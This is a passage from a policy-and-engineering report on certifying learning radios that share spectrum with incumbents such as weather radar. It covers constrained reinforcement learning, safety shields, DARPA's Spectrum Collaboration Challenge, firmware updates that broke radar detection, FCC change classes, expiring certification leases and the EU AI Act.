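Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The step size α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the estimate for a channel is 50, the access point receives a reward of 8, and its estimate for the next step is 60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate rises to 50 + 0.1 × (8 + 54 − 50) = 51.2. If there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. The radio also has to explore by occasionally trying a channel that looks worse, or it would learn little about channels it seldom uses.

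The radar plays no part in this procedure. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the radio collides with an incumbent. Acharya, Padhya and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Token Attention for Reliable Dynamic Spectrum Access under Bursty Primary-User Traffic*, do this in a simulation where four newcomers share 20 channels with 60 priority devices. A newcomer earns 3.0 points for delivering an urgent packet and loses 1.5 for colliding with a priority device. If p is the chance of a collision, and we ignore the smaller terms for delay:

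expected reward = 3.0 × (1 − p) − 1.5 × p

This is positive whenever p is below two-thirds, so with these weights, a radio that could choose between transmitting and staying silent would transmit even when it would probably interfere with a priority device. The break-even chance is one half for ordinary broadband packets, which earn 1.5 points, and 40% for routine sensor reports, which earn 1.0, so the incumbent's protection would depend on what the newcomer is sending.

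The trained policy (the rule that maps states to actions) succeeded on 92.53% of attempts to send a packet, compared with 89.94% for a simple rule that favours the emptiest channels and 83.53% for a plainer neural network. These are good results for the newcomers, but the 7.5% of attempts that failed include collisions with priority devices. A designer could raise the penalty, but no fixed penalty corresponds to a fixed amount of interference. The same penalty might keep the hotel's access point off the radar's channel when few guests are staying but fail when every room is full.

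### Putting a price on interference

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the permitted amount of interference directly:

maximise the expected sum of rewards

subject to: expected sum of interference costs ≤ budget

The cost might be 1 for every time slot the access point spends on a channel the radar is using, and 0 for every other slot. Most algorithms handle the budget with a multiplier, λ, which acts as a price. The learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the algorithm adjusts the price after each batch of experience:

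λ ← max(0, λ + β × (measured cost − budget))

If the radio exceeds its budget, the price rises, and if it stays below, the price falls. The step size β controls how quickly.

Suppose the radar's channel earns the access point 10 points per slot and the next best channel earns 6. The access point will leave the radar's channel once the price exceeds 4. Let the budget be 1% of slots, let the algorithm update the price after every 10,000 slots of 10 milliseconds (100 seconds), and let β be 0.1. While the access point is always on the radar's channel, the fraction of slots it spends there exceeds the budget by 0.99, so each update adds 0.099 to the price. The price passes 4 after 41 updates, so the access point stays on the radar's channel for more than an hour.

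After that, the access point is 0.01 under budget, and the price falls by 0.001 per update. When the price drops below 4, the access point returns for 100 seconds, which raises the price by 0.099 and keeps the access point away for the next 99 updates. In the long run it spends exactly 1% of its time on the radar's channel, as required, but each visit lasts 100 seconds. Real learners change their behaviour more gradually than this idealised one, and designers usually avoid such swings by making the price change much more slowly than the learner's behaviour. A manufacturer could also find a suitable starting price in simulation. But on site the price rises only after the access point has exceeded its budget, so the access point has to interfere before it learns to stop.

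The algorithm also has to measure the interference it is meant to limit, and it can do so only through the access point's detector. If the detector misses a radar, the algorithm records no interference, so an access point with a poor detector can appear to stay within its limit while transmitting over the radar all day.

### What a 1% budget allows

An interference limit can hold on average, with high probability or at every step. The 1% budget above holds only on average. Over 10,000 slots it permits 100 bad slots, which may be consecutive, so the access point may spend a second on the radar's channel. Under DFS, the whole network may transmit for only about 260 milliseconds after detecting the radar, and must then stay off the channel for at least 30 minutes. Over 30 minutes, the 1% budget allows 18 seconds, about 70 times as much.

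The timing of interference affects how much of the radar's picture is lost. A radar that turns once every 19 seconds sweeps through about 19 degrees in a second, so an unbroken second of interference could spoil a wedge that wide. If the same second were split into a hundred separate slots, each would affect about a fifth of a degree.

Because the limit applies to the expected cost, it can also average over units of the same model. If one access point in a hundred always used the radar's channel and the others never did, the average would be 1%. A limit on each device also does not restrict their combined use of the channel. If a hundred access points near the airport each spend a random 1% of their time on the radar's channel, at least one of them is there 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

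A high-probability limit might require that the chance of more than 100 bad slots in any 100-second period be at most one in a thousand. This is stricter, but a day has 864 such periods, so an access point could still exceed 100 bad slots almost once a day on average. The limit also doesn't restrict how many bad slots those periods contain. A limit at every step allows no bad slots. It is the closest to what a safety service needs and the hardest for a learner to meet, since a single wrong choice breaks it.

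### What two algorithms from 2026 guarantee

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a multiplier like λ for long-run budgets. For limits that apply at every step, they add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and becomes heavier as training continues.

They prove that as the weight of the squared penalty grows without bound, the best policy's expected violations of the per-step limits shrink to zero. They also prove that, for the long-run budgets, training keeps returning to policies that meet the budget or come arbitrarily close to it. Both results are asymptotic and don't bound how much a radio might interfere after a given amount of training. In the experiments, the weight stopped growing at 100,000.

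The first proof also assumes that any policy that meets a limit in total meets it in expectation at every step. This assumption rules out the case from the 1% budget where a radio stays quiet for 99 seconds and then transmits over the radar for one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks stringent, and point to earlier work on restricting the available policies so that it holds. A certifier would have to check that the manufacturer had restricted the policies this way.

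Their main simulation has a group of drones that act as flying base stations. The drones must deliver all their position messages to one another while they send as much data as possible to the ground:

| Method | Data rate | All position messages delivered? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without constraints | about 70 Mbps | No |
| An existing method with a price on violations | about 60 Mbps | No |
| Peng and colleagues, learning only | about 48 Mbps | Yes |
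| Peng and colleagues, with a safety check | about 55 Mbps | Yes |

Meeting the requirement reduced the data rate by about a fifth from its unconstrained level. Penalizing violations does not guarantee that an algorithm will meet the requirement, since the one in the second row also did so and still settled short. All these limits protect the drones and their own messages, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would protect an outside incumbent.

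*SliceFed*, by Mohammadi, Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues (2026), comes closer to an interference limit. Each mobile base station learns how to divide its capacity between services, and has a budget for the interference it causes to users of neighbouring cells. The expected excess over this budget must be at most zero, and interference below the budget counts as zero excess. Low interference in one time slot therefore can't offset an excess in another, so in theory the limit forbids any excess.

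The algorithm enforces the interference budget less strictly. It raises the penalty for interference according to the average excess it estimates from recent experience, so the penalty rises only after a base station has exceeded its budget. These violations are harmless in simulation, but base stations learning this way on a live network would cause real interference. Mohammadi and colleagues report that their method met a one-millisecond delay limit almost 100% of the time and outperformed equal division, random allocation and a rule based on queue lengths. The near-100% figure covers the operator's own urgent traffic, not compliance with the interference budget.

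### Checking an action before the radio carries it out

Peng and colleagues train the policy in simulation, but once the drones are flying they rely on a separate program, called a safety shield, rather than on their proofs. The shield checks each action before the drone takes it, much as a policy reasoner checks transmissions. If the action would bring two drones too close together or drain a battery too far, the shield makes the drone hover and stops it from transmitting. With the shield, the policy also settled earlier in training, by about episode 2,000, and reached a higher data rate because it spent less time on unsafe options.

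Ibrahim and Nordin (2026), in *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, apply such a check to radio interference. In their simulation, 30 devices share four channels, and a learner picks which devices transmit in each slot. About 34% of device pairs can't transmit together, and a graph records which ones. If the learner proposes a set containing such a pair, the checker removes devices until no conflict remains.

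No conflicting set gets through, even while the learner is still training, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what it has learned. Over 1,000 slots, a learner with no check sent about 4,000 packets, one with a simple check sent between 2,300 and 2,700, and Ibrahim and Nordin's full system sent only about 1,000. Most of the additional loss beyond the simple check comes from a mechanism that takes control away from a learner whose proposals often need correcting, and then lets only one device transmit at a time. They deliberately set this mechanism very strictly, and the learner kept control in only about one decision in a thousand. They describe the loss of performance as minimal in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with a three-quarters drop in packets sent.

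The learner seems to have learned little about avoiding conflicts. Four devices form six pairs, so if the conflicts are spread evenly, a random group of four has no conflict with probability 0.66^6, or about 8%. Random proposals would therefore need correcting in about 920 of 1,000 slots. The trained learner's proposals needed 900 to 1,000 corrections. One possible reason is that the algorithm trained on the corrected choices, so the learner was barely penalized for unsafe proposals. Nearly all the safety came from the checker, and the learner would be dangerous without it.

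The guarantee also depends on the graph capturing all harmful interference. The graph lists only pairs, so it can miss the combined interference from several neighbours. If a receiver can tolerate one unit of interference and three neighbours each contribute half a unit, every pair passes the check, but the total of 1.5 units exceeds the limit. For the hotel's access point, the equivalent of the graph would be a reliable record of which channels the radar is using, which again has to come from a detector or a coordinator.

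### DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

DARPA compared learning radios with hand-written ones on a much larger scale in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2), which began in 2016 according to *Overview of the Colosseum* (2019). Each team built a radio network that had to share a band with other teams' networks, whose designs it didn't know. The matches took place on Colosseum, a system with 128 software-defined radios and an emulator that reproduces how signals travel between them. Fifteen teams competed in the second preliminary event (DARPA, 2018), and ten reached the final in October 2019.

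The scoring in the DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge penalized teams for causing interference. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, by Bowyer, Greene and colleagues, describes the rules from the point of view of GatorWings, the University of Florida team that eventually won. A team earned points for each stream of data it delivered with the required speed and delay. If any team fell below a threshold, every team's score dropped to that of the weakest. With a threshold of 50 and individual scores of 80, 60 and 30, all three teams would receive 30. A competitor's paper, *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), notes that a team therefore couldn't win through greed alone. The trade publication RCR Wireless reports that in the last round, each team first played with 5 MHz of its own and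 then had to beat that result in a band open to everyone.

According to Shea (2020), in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, some matches included incumbents that reported which channels they were using, how much interference they were receiving, how much they could tolerate and when anyone exceeded that level. Shea, who co-led GatorWings, shows one match in which the radios protected a vehicle's radar and another in which a different team broke the protection. The airport's radar sends the hotel no such reports. SC2 is therefore evidence that radios can respond within seconds when an incumbent reports interference, but it is weaker evidence about radios that have to infer it. Shea considers incumbent protection achievable with acceptable efficiency, but lists certification and enforcement among the subjects that still need work.

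### How much the winners relied on learning

By the team's own account, GatorWings used learning only to choose channels, while conventional optimisation and hand-written procedures decided which data to send and when. Its radios could use up to 40 channels and ten time slots, or 400 pockets of spectrum, to carry more than 100 streams of data. That allows 100^400 possible schedules, and Shea concluded that no machine-learning "black box" could solve the whole problem. DARPA (2019) described a much larger role for learning, crediting the team with using reinforcement learning to make the best use of each pocket.

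Bowyer and colleagues had to simplify even the choice of channels drastically. They reduced the state to five numbers for each opposing team: the two teams' scores relative to the threshold, whether the opponent had the lowest score, how much bandwidth the opponent used, and how much of that bandwidth GatorWings was also using. After rounding, this gave 80,000 states, with 20 possible actions in each. They trained the policy offline on past matches, with the match score as the reward, and used a neural network to fill in the combinations that had never occurred.

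Bowyer and colleagues then compared the learned policy with the team's expert system, a set of hand-written rules for choosing channels. In ten pairs of matches against the same opponents, the expert system won four, the learned policy won one, and five were about equal. Ten pairs are too few to rank the two methods, especially since the teams' positions sometimes differed within a pair. The learned policy sometimes used too many channels, which may explain its losses. Perhaps it did so because heavy use earned the highest score on average. Heavy use worked well when the networks were far apart but did damage when they were close together. A limit on average interference has the same weakness, because low interference in some places can offset harmful interference in others.

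In one match, both opponents reported high scores while doing badly. The expert system relied on these reports and used more channels. The learned policy used few, apparently because it had learned from earlier matches that these teams' reports were unreliable. Both methods still ended with terrible scores.

That strength depended on recognising opponents. GatorWings trained a separate policy for each team it had met and identified teams by the style of their messages. In the last few weeks of the competition, the other teams rapidly changed their strategies and probably their radios. Shea reports that the learned policy "couldn't catch up", so GatorWings switched to the expert system. The team then won by one point, according to DARPA.

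This is strong evidence against relying on a fixed policy among unfamiliar partners, though it comes from one team and Shea's slides give no scores for those weeks. It is weaker evidence about radios that keep learning, because the policy did not train during matches. Shea suggests that more exploration and a way to switch between methods might have helped. The challenge also favoured learning, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed scenarios to encourage collaboration and machine learning, according to its *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2018).

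GatorWings' radios also depended on an elected leader. According to *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks* (2021), the first- and third-placed teams each elected one to make decisions for the whole network. Such a network can lose coordination if its leader is jammed or moves out of range.

After the competition, team members Shea and Wong got a much better result from learning. In *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, they put five identical networks on Colosseum and let a neural network choose how many of 20 channels each should use. They trained it on eight runs, fixed the policy and ran it five more times. It scored 16,751 on average, 48% more than when the channels were split equally, four to each network. The networks usually took five channels each, and those far enough apart used the same ones.

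The gain is large and consistent, since the worst run with learning beat the best run with equal shares by more than a third. But all five networks used the same radio and the same policy, and they started in the same positions in every test run. Shea and Wong left mixed groups for future work, so the experiment didn't test the condition under which the learned policy had failed in the competition.

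### Learners that change one another's surroundings

A radio's neighbours can also change because they are learning. In the price example, the access point stays off the radar's channel because the price has reached 4, the difference between 10 points there and 6 elsewhere. Suppose other learning access points move into the building next door and crowd the remaining channels, so that the best of those channels earns only 3 points. The radar's channel is then worth 7 points more, and the access point returns to it, even though neither its software nor the radar has changed. The price rises by 0.099 per update, so it takes another 31 updates, or about 50 minutes of interference, to exceed 7 and make the access point leave again.

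Experiments by Elliott and colleagues show that a method's performance can depend heavily on how many radars share the band. For comparison, they tested a simple sense-and-avoid rule that transmits in the widest free stretch of the latest snapshot. When a single radar used the band, this rule earned a higher average reward than any learned method in all five sets of data. With three such radars in one of the recorded bands, its average reward fell from 0.16 to −20.2. Three radars using Elliott and colleagues' own learning method averaged −0.05, and their transmissions overlapped with others across about a twentieth as much bandwidth as those of the three sense-and-avoid radars.

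Part of this collapse comes from how the simulation defines a collision. A radar's frequencies remain reserved while it listens for echoes, but a rule based on a single snapshot treats those pauses as free spectrum. Copies of the same rule also tend to choose the same gap. Still, a laboratory that tested one radio at a time would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. Testing radios together is much more work, because 20 certified models can form 1,140 different groups of three.

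These results come from simulation and from recordings that Elliott and colleagues made over the air in two campus buildings. The recorded transmitters can't react to the radars. A real Wi-Fi network would move or retransmit when a radar interfered with it, and that would change what the radar should do next. So Elliott and colleagues describe the work as a step towards live tests, not as proof that the system is ready for use.

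### What a test of a frozen copy shows

Elliott and colleagues, Acharya and colleagues, and Shea and Wong all measured performance with a fixed policy that no longer explored. If a radio keeps learning after it leaves the factory, such results describe only how it performs when it leaves.

Freezing the policy isn't always safer. Elliott and colleagues trained some radars alone and then put them in a band with others. With one standard learning method, the average reward was about −8 when the radars began sharing the band and rose to about −1 with continued training. A frozen copy would have stayed at about −8. A regulator that forbids learning after sale to avoid its risks therefore accepts the risk that the radio will keep making mistakes that more experience would have corrected.

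A test could instead examine the learning process by training many copies in different surroundings and checking the results. Each training run then counts as one trial, however many transmissions it contains. Acharya and colleagues trained five copies of their system and ran each for 10,000 steps. All five beat the simple rule, but an exact test of five wins out of five gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. By the arithmetic used for the DFS trials, if five training runs all produce a safe radio, up to 45% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. Sixty safe runs would reduce that limit to about 5%.

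Training environments also have to resemble the places where the radios will operate. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated scenarios for each of several levels of contention. Overlapping frequencies alone reduced the incumbent's protection only slightly, but deliberately placing transmitters close to it reduced protection much more. The overall protection rate therefore depends on how often the simulation's designer puts a transmitter next to an incumbent. The paper cautions that statistical resampling doesn't turn its figures into estimates of real-world protection, and running more scenarios in the same simulator wouldn't either.

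Exploration adds a risk that testing a frozen copy can't reveal. Suppose the hotel's access point chooses among 24 channels every ten seconds and picks at random 1% of the time. It makes 8,640 choices a day, about 86 of them random, and three or four of those put it on the radar's channel. That is about 36 seconds a day, far less than a 1% budget allows, but each visit lasts almost 40 times as long as the 260 milliseconds allowed under DFS. None of these visits would occur in a laboratory test with exploration switched off. To prevent them in the hotel, the manufacturer would have to exclude the radar's channel from both random and learned choices, using a check that the learning algorithm can't alter.

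## Keeping an approval valid when the software or the model changes

A check that the learning algorithm can't alter protects the radar only if the manufacturer leaves it unchanged too. Manufacturers of 5 GHz equipment often send out new firmware, the software that runs a device. In 2008 NTIA and the FCC found a product that was still certified but no longer detected radar, because its manufacturer had changed the firmware after certification. According to Sanders and colleagues, the changes were not supposed to affect DFS.

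### Updates that disabled radar detection by accident

Other products had the same fault. When the FAA or the FCC reported that a certified device was disturbing a weather radar, NTIA tested the device and usually found that new firmware was the cause. Sanders and colleagues give no count of these cases. They point out that a device can run for years without causing interference and then start causing it after an update, so a good record is weak evidence of how the device will behave once its software has changed.

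Manufacturers had little chance of noticing that an access point had stopped detecting radar. A firmware engineer can easily check whether an access point still connects, but checking DFS takes a radar pulse generator, which these engineers normally didn't have. DFS test instruments came on the market only around 2010. Customers are unlikely to report the fault either, because the access point keeps its channel and never interrupts their connection.

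With the right equipment, a complete failure is easy to detect. If the old firmware caught 90% of bursts, it would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Five straight misses after an update almost certainly mean a fault, and the test takes about a minute. Partial damage takes longer to find. An engineer needs about 70 bursts of the affected type to have roughly an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

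The rules generally did not require even the short test. A model needed new tests only after a major change, such as a different amplifier or antenna. Sanders and colleagues consider it impractical to recertify a model after every update because DFS tests are slow and expensive. They conclude that the only sure way to find out whether new firmware has damaged DFS seems to be to release it and wait for interference. That is true for a company that neither buys the test instruments nor pays a laboratory, but a company that can do either can test the firmware before release. The FCC doesn't track which software versions certified devices run, and investigators can have trouble comparing a device's current version with the certified one.

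A ban on updates would leave older devices unable to recognise waveforms that the FCC adds to the test to protect other radars. Manufacturers informally estimate that half of their DFS devices are still in use ten years after purchase. Even with updates, Sanders and colleagues expect interference to continue for a long time while manufacturers write new firmware and owners install it. An approval therefore has to permit some changes, and the rules have to specify which ones need a new test.

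### How US rules came to classify changes

The US rules date from a time when changing a radio's frequency or power meant changing its circuits. The result was in effect a new device, so the manufacturer had to file a complete application, with photographs and circuit diagrams, and put a new identification number on the product. For smaller alterations there were two classes of permissive change, which US rules allow without a new certification. The FCC's *Authorization and Use of Software Defined Radios* (2001) added a third class for radios whose frequency, power or modulation can be changed in software. The three classes now work roughly like this:

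| Class | Kind of change | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Does not worsen the characteristics reported at certification | Nothing |
| II | Worsens them, but the radio still meets the rules | Send a description and test results, and wait for acceptance before selling the changed version |
| III | Software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequency, power or modulation, or (since 2005) changes the circumstances in which it transmits | Send a description and test results with the new software loaded, and wait for acceptance before loading it into any radio |

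A radio qualifies for Class III only if the manufacturer declared it software-defined in the original application. The FCC also required manufacturers to test each radio program together with the hardware, because engineers could not yet predict a radio's emissions from either one alone. Vanu, a company that made software radios, argued that testing only the software that directly controls the transmitter would be enough. That would have made updates to the rest of the radio much cheaper, but the FCC kept the broader requirement.

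The American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas trade group, wanted a limit on how many combinations of hardware and software one approval could cover. The FCC declined, saying it had no reason to expect so many combinations that compliance would be hard to determine. That was reasonable for radios whose manufacturers updated the software a few times a year. But if every radio retrains itself, there can be as many combinations as radios, and they can change every night.

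Two years later, the FCC's *Facilitating Opportunities for Flexible, Efficient, and Reliable Spectrum Use* (2003) reported that no manufacturer had applied under the new procedure. Declaring a radio as software-defined was optional and brought extra security requirements, and some manufacturers had certified devices that met the definition without declaring them. The FCC also had doubts about inspecting software. Its staff could request the source code, but manufacturers compile the code before loading it, so the staff couldn't directly compare the source code with the software on the radio. They might also struggle to tell whether a change affected compliance.

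The same document asked how to test cognitive radios. A laboratory tests most transmitters under one or a few input conditions, but a cognitive radio's output depends on what it senses. The FCC therefore suggested feeding it a variety of standard signals and measuring:

- which frequencies it scans and how weak a signal it can detect
- whether it correctly decides that a channel is occupied
- how long it listens before treating a channel as free, and how soon it checks again
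- how quickly it leaves when another user appears

For radios that rely on their location, the laboratory would also check what happens when the location signal disappears. The FCC expected to write such tests separately for each new set of rules, as it was doing for DFS, but thought it might eventually need a general framework. These tests suit a learned rule as well as a hand-written one, but none on the list checks whether the radio would respond the same way after another month of learning.

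The FCC's *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2005) came closer to addressing updates by broadening the definition of a software defined radio. The 2001 definition covered only software that set frequency range, modulation or maximum power. A DFS algorithm decides whether the radio may use a frequency at a given moment, so an update could disable it without changing any of those three settings. The new definition added software that changes "the circumstances under which the transmitter operates in accordance with Commission rules", and the FCC reworded Class III to match.

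That wording, written three years before the 2008 failure, describes it well. But the FCC required the software-defined category only for radios whose software is expected to be modified by someone other than the manufacturer. It said that nothing would change for the vast majority of devices, including Wi-Fi equipment. A manufacturer that writes all the updates for its own access points can therefore avoid Class III, which would require it to submit test results before changing how the radio decides to transmit.

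### A bug fix, a retrained model and weights that change in the hotel

Suppose the manufacturer of the hotel's access point fixes a fault in the guest login page. The fix does not affect the radio's emissions, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file anything. A fix to the packet-scheduling software is harder to classify. The manufacturer would probably treat it as Class I, since power and frequency stay the same. But if the new schedule leaves shorter gaps between packets, the access point has less time to listen for radar. The manufacturer can find this out only by repeating the DFS test, and it doesn't have to send anyone test results for a Class I change. The procedure relies on manufacturers to judge which updates are harmless, and in 2008 one apparently judged wrongly.

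A manufacturer might collect data from many buildings, retrain the model that chooses channels, and send the same new weights to every unit. The update fits Class I if the model only ranks channels that a fixed detector has cleared and can't affect how long the detector listens. The classification is harder if the retrained model is the radar detector, because the radio's emissions in bench tests are unchanged but the detector may now catch more bursts of one type and fewer of another.

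A fall in the detection score might count as worse performance and put the update in Class II. But a detector that catches 85% of bursts will score between 23 and 28 out of 30 in most runs, so a drop from 27 to 24 could be due to chance. Class III describes the change best, because a different detector changes the circumstances in which the access point transmits. But the manufacturer can use Class III only if it declared the access point as software-defined. The definitions of the three classes don't mention retraining, and a manufacturer could reasonably defend more than one answer.

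The classes are hardest to apply when the access point adjusts its own weights in the hotel every night. The weights could be read as software, because they determine what the radio does. Someone would then have to classify each night's adjustment, and under Class III, the radio couldn't use the new weights until the FCC or a certification body had accepted them. For 100,000 units, this would require 36.5 million filings a year.

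On another reading, the weights are data, like a stored list of busy channels, and the software is the learning algorithm, which stays the same, so nothing has legally changed and the original approval covers whatever the access point learns. This is practical, but it makes the approval very broad if the laboratory tested only the weights the radio shipped with. The 2001 security rule has the same ambiguity. It requires manufacturers to ensure that only approved software can be loaded into a software-defined radio, but nobody loads the weights a radio learns for itself.

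The manufacturer can design the radio to avoid most of this uncertainty. If the detector, the rule checker and the link to the transmitter are fixed, and the learned part can only choose among channels they have cleared, both readings give nearly the same answer, because the nightly changes can't worsen anything the laboratory measured. The manufacturer would then need to repeat the DFS test only when it updated one of the fixed parts or anything that affects how long the detector listens.

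### Approvals that lapse unless someone renews them

A design of this kind helps only if the fixed parts are correct, and the weather radar failures came from detectors that had passed the test. Around 2007, John Chapin of Vanu and William Lehr of MIT proposed time-limited leases to limit the damage when a certified radio turns out to be faulty. A radio with such a lease may transmit for a set period, after which it must stop unless an authority renews the lease. Chapin and Lehr compare this to the time limit in trial software.

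The lease needs a small subsystem in the radio, with a processor, a clock with its own battery, and memory for the current leases and cryptographic keys. It is best placed where the rest of the radio sends its settings to the transmitter. Each lease lists a frequency range, a power limit, a bandwidth limit and an expiry time. Before the radio changes its settings, the subsystem looks for a lease that permits the new ones. If a lease expires while the radio is transmitting, the subsystem switches the transmitter off or puts it in another safe state.

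This subsystem enforces the leases and uses a clock to determine when they expire. Chapin and Lehr considered writing the leases in DARPA's XG policy language, but thought the program that interprets it was probably too complex to verify for this purpose. A table of limits is much easier to check, and engineers can test the subsystem against any sequence of bits that the rest of the radio might send it.

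To renew a lease, the authority sends a short message containing the permitted settings and a new expiry time. It signs the message with a private key, and the subsystem checks the signature with the matching public key. The message can travel over an insecure connection because nobody without the private key can produce a valid one. Checking the signature might take several seconds on a small processor, but this hardly matters if leases last for hours or months. The clock also needs protection, or an owner could set it back and keep transmitting after the lease expires. Chapin and Lehr suggest a satellite positioning receiver, a battery-backed clock chip or signed time messages.

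An expiring lease ends permission even for faulty radios that a shutdown command would miss. Suppose 100,000 access points have a bad model, and 5% of them are switched off or have no internet connection when the manufacturer sends the command. The command stops 95,000, but the other 5,000 may start transmitting again later without ever having received it. With 90-day leases, the authority stops renewing, and all 100,000 lose their permission within 90 days, or after 45 days on average if the expiry dates are spread evenly. The authority can stop the radios it can reach much sooner by sending them a replacement lease that expires almost at once.

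A shorter lease reduces the delay but makes the radio more dependent on its network connection. Chapin and Lehr consider leases of less than an hour or two unsuitable for most purposes, because a temporary network failure would silence working radios. They suggest starting an innovative radio with a three-month certification lease, then renewing it for 12 months and later for three years as evidence of safe operation builds up. This makes sense if the radio's software stays the same, but a safe first year is weaker evidence about the third if the radio keeps learning. A regulator might therefore keep a learning radio's leases short, or lengthen them only for the parts that don't change.

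The subsystem also can't usually tell which software is running in the rest of the radio, although Chapin and Lehr note an exception for radios with special hardware that verifies software versions. Without such hardware, a regulator can't make a lease valid for one model only. It can limit the radio's frequencies, its power and how long its permission lasts, but it has to trust the manufacturer about which weights the radio uses. A dishonest manufacturer could also build in a secret way to renew the leases. Chapin and Lehr accept that leases can't force an unwilling manufacturer to comply, so leases mainly protect against mistakes.

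Spectrum coordinators issue permissions that are similar to leases, and CBRS shows that renewal can work on a large scale. But a coordinator renews a permission if the frequency is still available at the radio's location, without checking whether an update has damaged the radio's software. For a certification lease, someone would need to collect evidence about the software and decide whether to renew.

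### Where leases fall short

Chapin and Lehr admit that a lease is suitable only if the radio can misbehave for a limited time without unacceptable harm. In their examples, interference with a non-essential commercial service is acceptable, but interference with life-critical communications is not. The airport's weather radar protects aircraft, so even a 90-day lease would be far too long to be the radar's main protection. The hotel's access point would still need a thoroughly tested barrier around the radar's channel. Leases could cover the access point's behaviour on other channels, where a bad model would mostly slow the neighbours' Wi-Fi.

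The other limit is that the authority won't know which leases to stop renewing unless someone traces the interference to the device that caused it. Interference from advanced radios is often brief, and it may be the sum of signals from many devices made by several manufacturers, with each device within its own limit. Chapin and Lehr suggest that radios keep a log of their recent decisions, which investigators could request over the air. Learning adds another difficulty because units of the same model may behave differently. If one access point in a thousand has learned to use the radar's channel, the authority has to choose between stopping that unit and stopping every unit of that model.

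Leases can also create problems for people who use the radio. A ship at sea might be out of contact when its lease expires, so Chapin and Lehr propose that only the advanced functions lapse, leaving a basic mode with permanent approval. A manufacturer that controls renewals could charge for them or force customers to buy a new model. A guaranteed lifetime with compensation, or a trusted third party in control of renewals, would reduce this risk.

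Cheaper certification might also tempt manufacturers to do less testing. Chapin and Lehr expect the opposite, because a manufacturer whose radios stop working has angry customers. They offer no data, but the industry's reaction to the DFS suspension somewhat supports them. A lapsed lease would hurt manufacturers more than the suspension, because it would also stop devices already in use.

### The FCC's 2026 proposals

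In July 2026, US certifications still had no expiry date. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC asks whether they should have one. Its motive is security, not interference from learning radios. The document concerns the Covered List, which names equipment and services that US authorities consider an unacceptable risk to national security.

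The FCC asks whether ten years is a suitable term, and whether renewal should be automatic or require an application. It also asks whether expiry should end only the sale of a model or its operation as well. If only sales end, any interference from access points already on rooftops could continue. If operation has to end too, the FCC still needs a way to make the access points stop operating, and the proposal doesn't describe a clock in the radio like Chapin and Lehr's. Ten years is also far too long to control a model that changes every night, because the hotel's access point would have adjusted its weights about 3,650 times before anyone reviewed its approval.

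The FCC also wants to make it easier to revoke an approval. In most cases, it must now follow the procedure for revoking a radio station's licence, which is more than 70 years old and requires a hearing unless the holder waives it. Under a lease, the authority could end an approval just by declining to renew it.

A ban on updates can block security fixes, as the same proceeding shows. In October 2025 the FCC barred permissive changes to equipment on the Covered List. In March 2026 it added consumer routers produced abroad to the list, except those with special approval. This would have cut off security updates for routers people already owned, so the FCC's engineering office waived the ban for such updates the same day. In May the office extended the waiver to 2029 and widened it to include Class II software changes.

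The FCC now proposes to make this exception permanent for equipment it has already authorised. The exception would cover updates that fix vulnerabilities, maintain existing functions or keep a device compatible with other systems. If a similar rule applied to learning radios, a security patch would qualify, but a model retrained so that the radio carries more data probably would not, because it would improve performance rather than maintain an existing function.

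The FCC has adopted a much stricter rule for companies named on the Covered List. Any modification to their equipment now requires full certification, even if it would otherwise be a Class I change. This closes the gap that let the 2008 firmware through, but the FCC adopted the rule because of who makes the equipment, and applying it to every manufacturer's monthly updates would be very expensive.

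The FCC is also considering whether to require manufacturers to disclose a list of the software components in their products. That could help investigators who don't know what a certified device is running. It would help less with a learning radio, because the list might stay the same when the weights change. The term limits, the permanent exception for updates and the component lists were all still proposals when the FCC released the document on 23 July 2026.

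### Changes that the manufacturer fixes in advance

European law puts more of the initial responsibility on the manufacturer. Under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014, the manufacturer assesses a radio against the legal requirements and declares that it conforms. A manufacturer that fully applies the official European standards for using spectrum can usually do this without an outside assessor. It must also take account of later design changes. The directive lets the European Commission designate classes of equipment that may accept only software shown to comply in combination with the hardware, a requirement much like the American rule of 2001.

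Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, included it in the technical documentation and had it covered by the initial assessment.

For the hotel's access point, the manufacturer might document that the weights for ranking channels can change every night, but the detector and the rule checker cannot. It could also state that the access point will run a fixed set of simulated cases after each round of learning and restore the previous weights if it fails any of them. The assessor would then examine the permitted range of change and the procedure for staying within it. The legal status of the nightly adjustments would be much clearer than under the American classes, though the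 assessor would still have to judge whether the simulated cases resemble the hotel.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act's high-risk rules would cover the access point. The Radio Equipment Directive is on the Act's list of product laws, but a product under those laws counts as high-risk only if it requires third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. A learned radar detector might count as a safety component, since its failure could endanger aircraft. But a manufacturer that fully applies the European standards may not need third-party assessment, which would arguably leave its access point outside the high-risk category.

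The high-risk rules for such products also apply later than other parts of the Act. The original text applied them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. These rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights, so radio law would still govern interference that only spoils a television picture.

### Monitoring learned models in mobile networks

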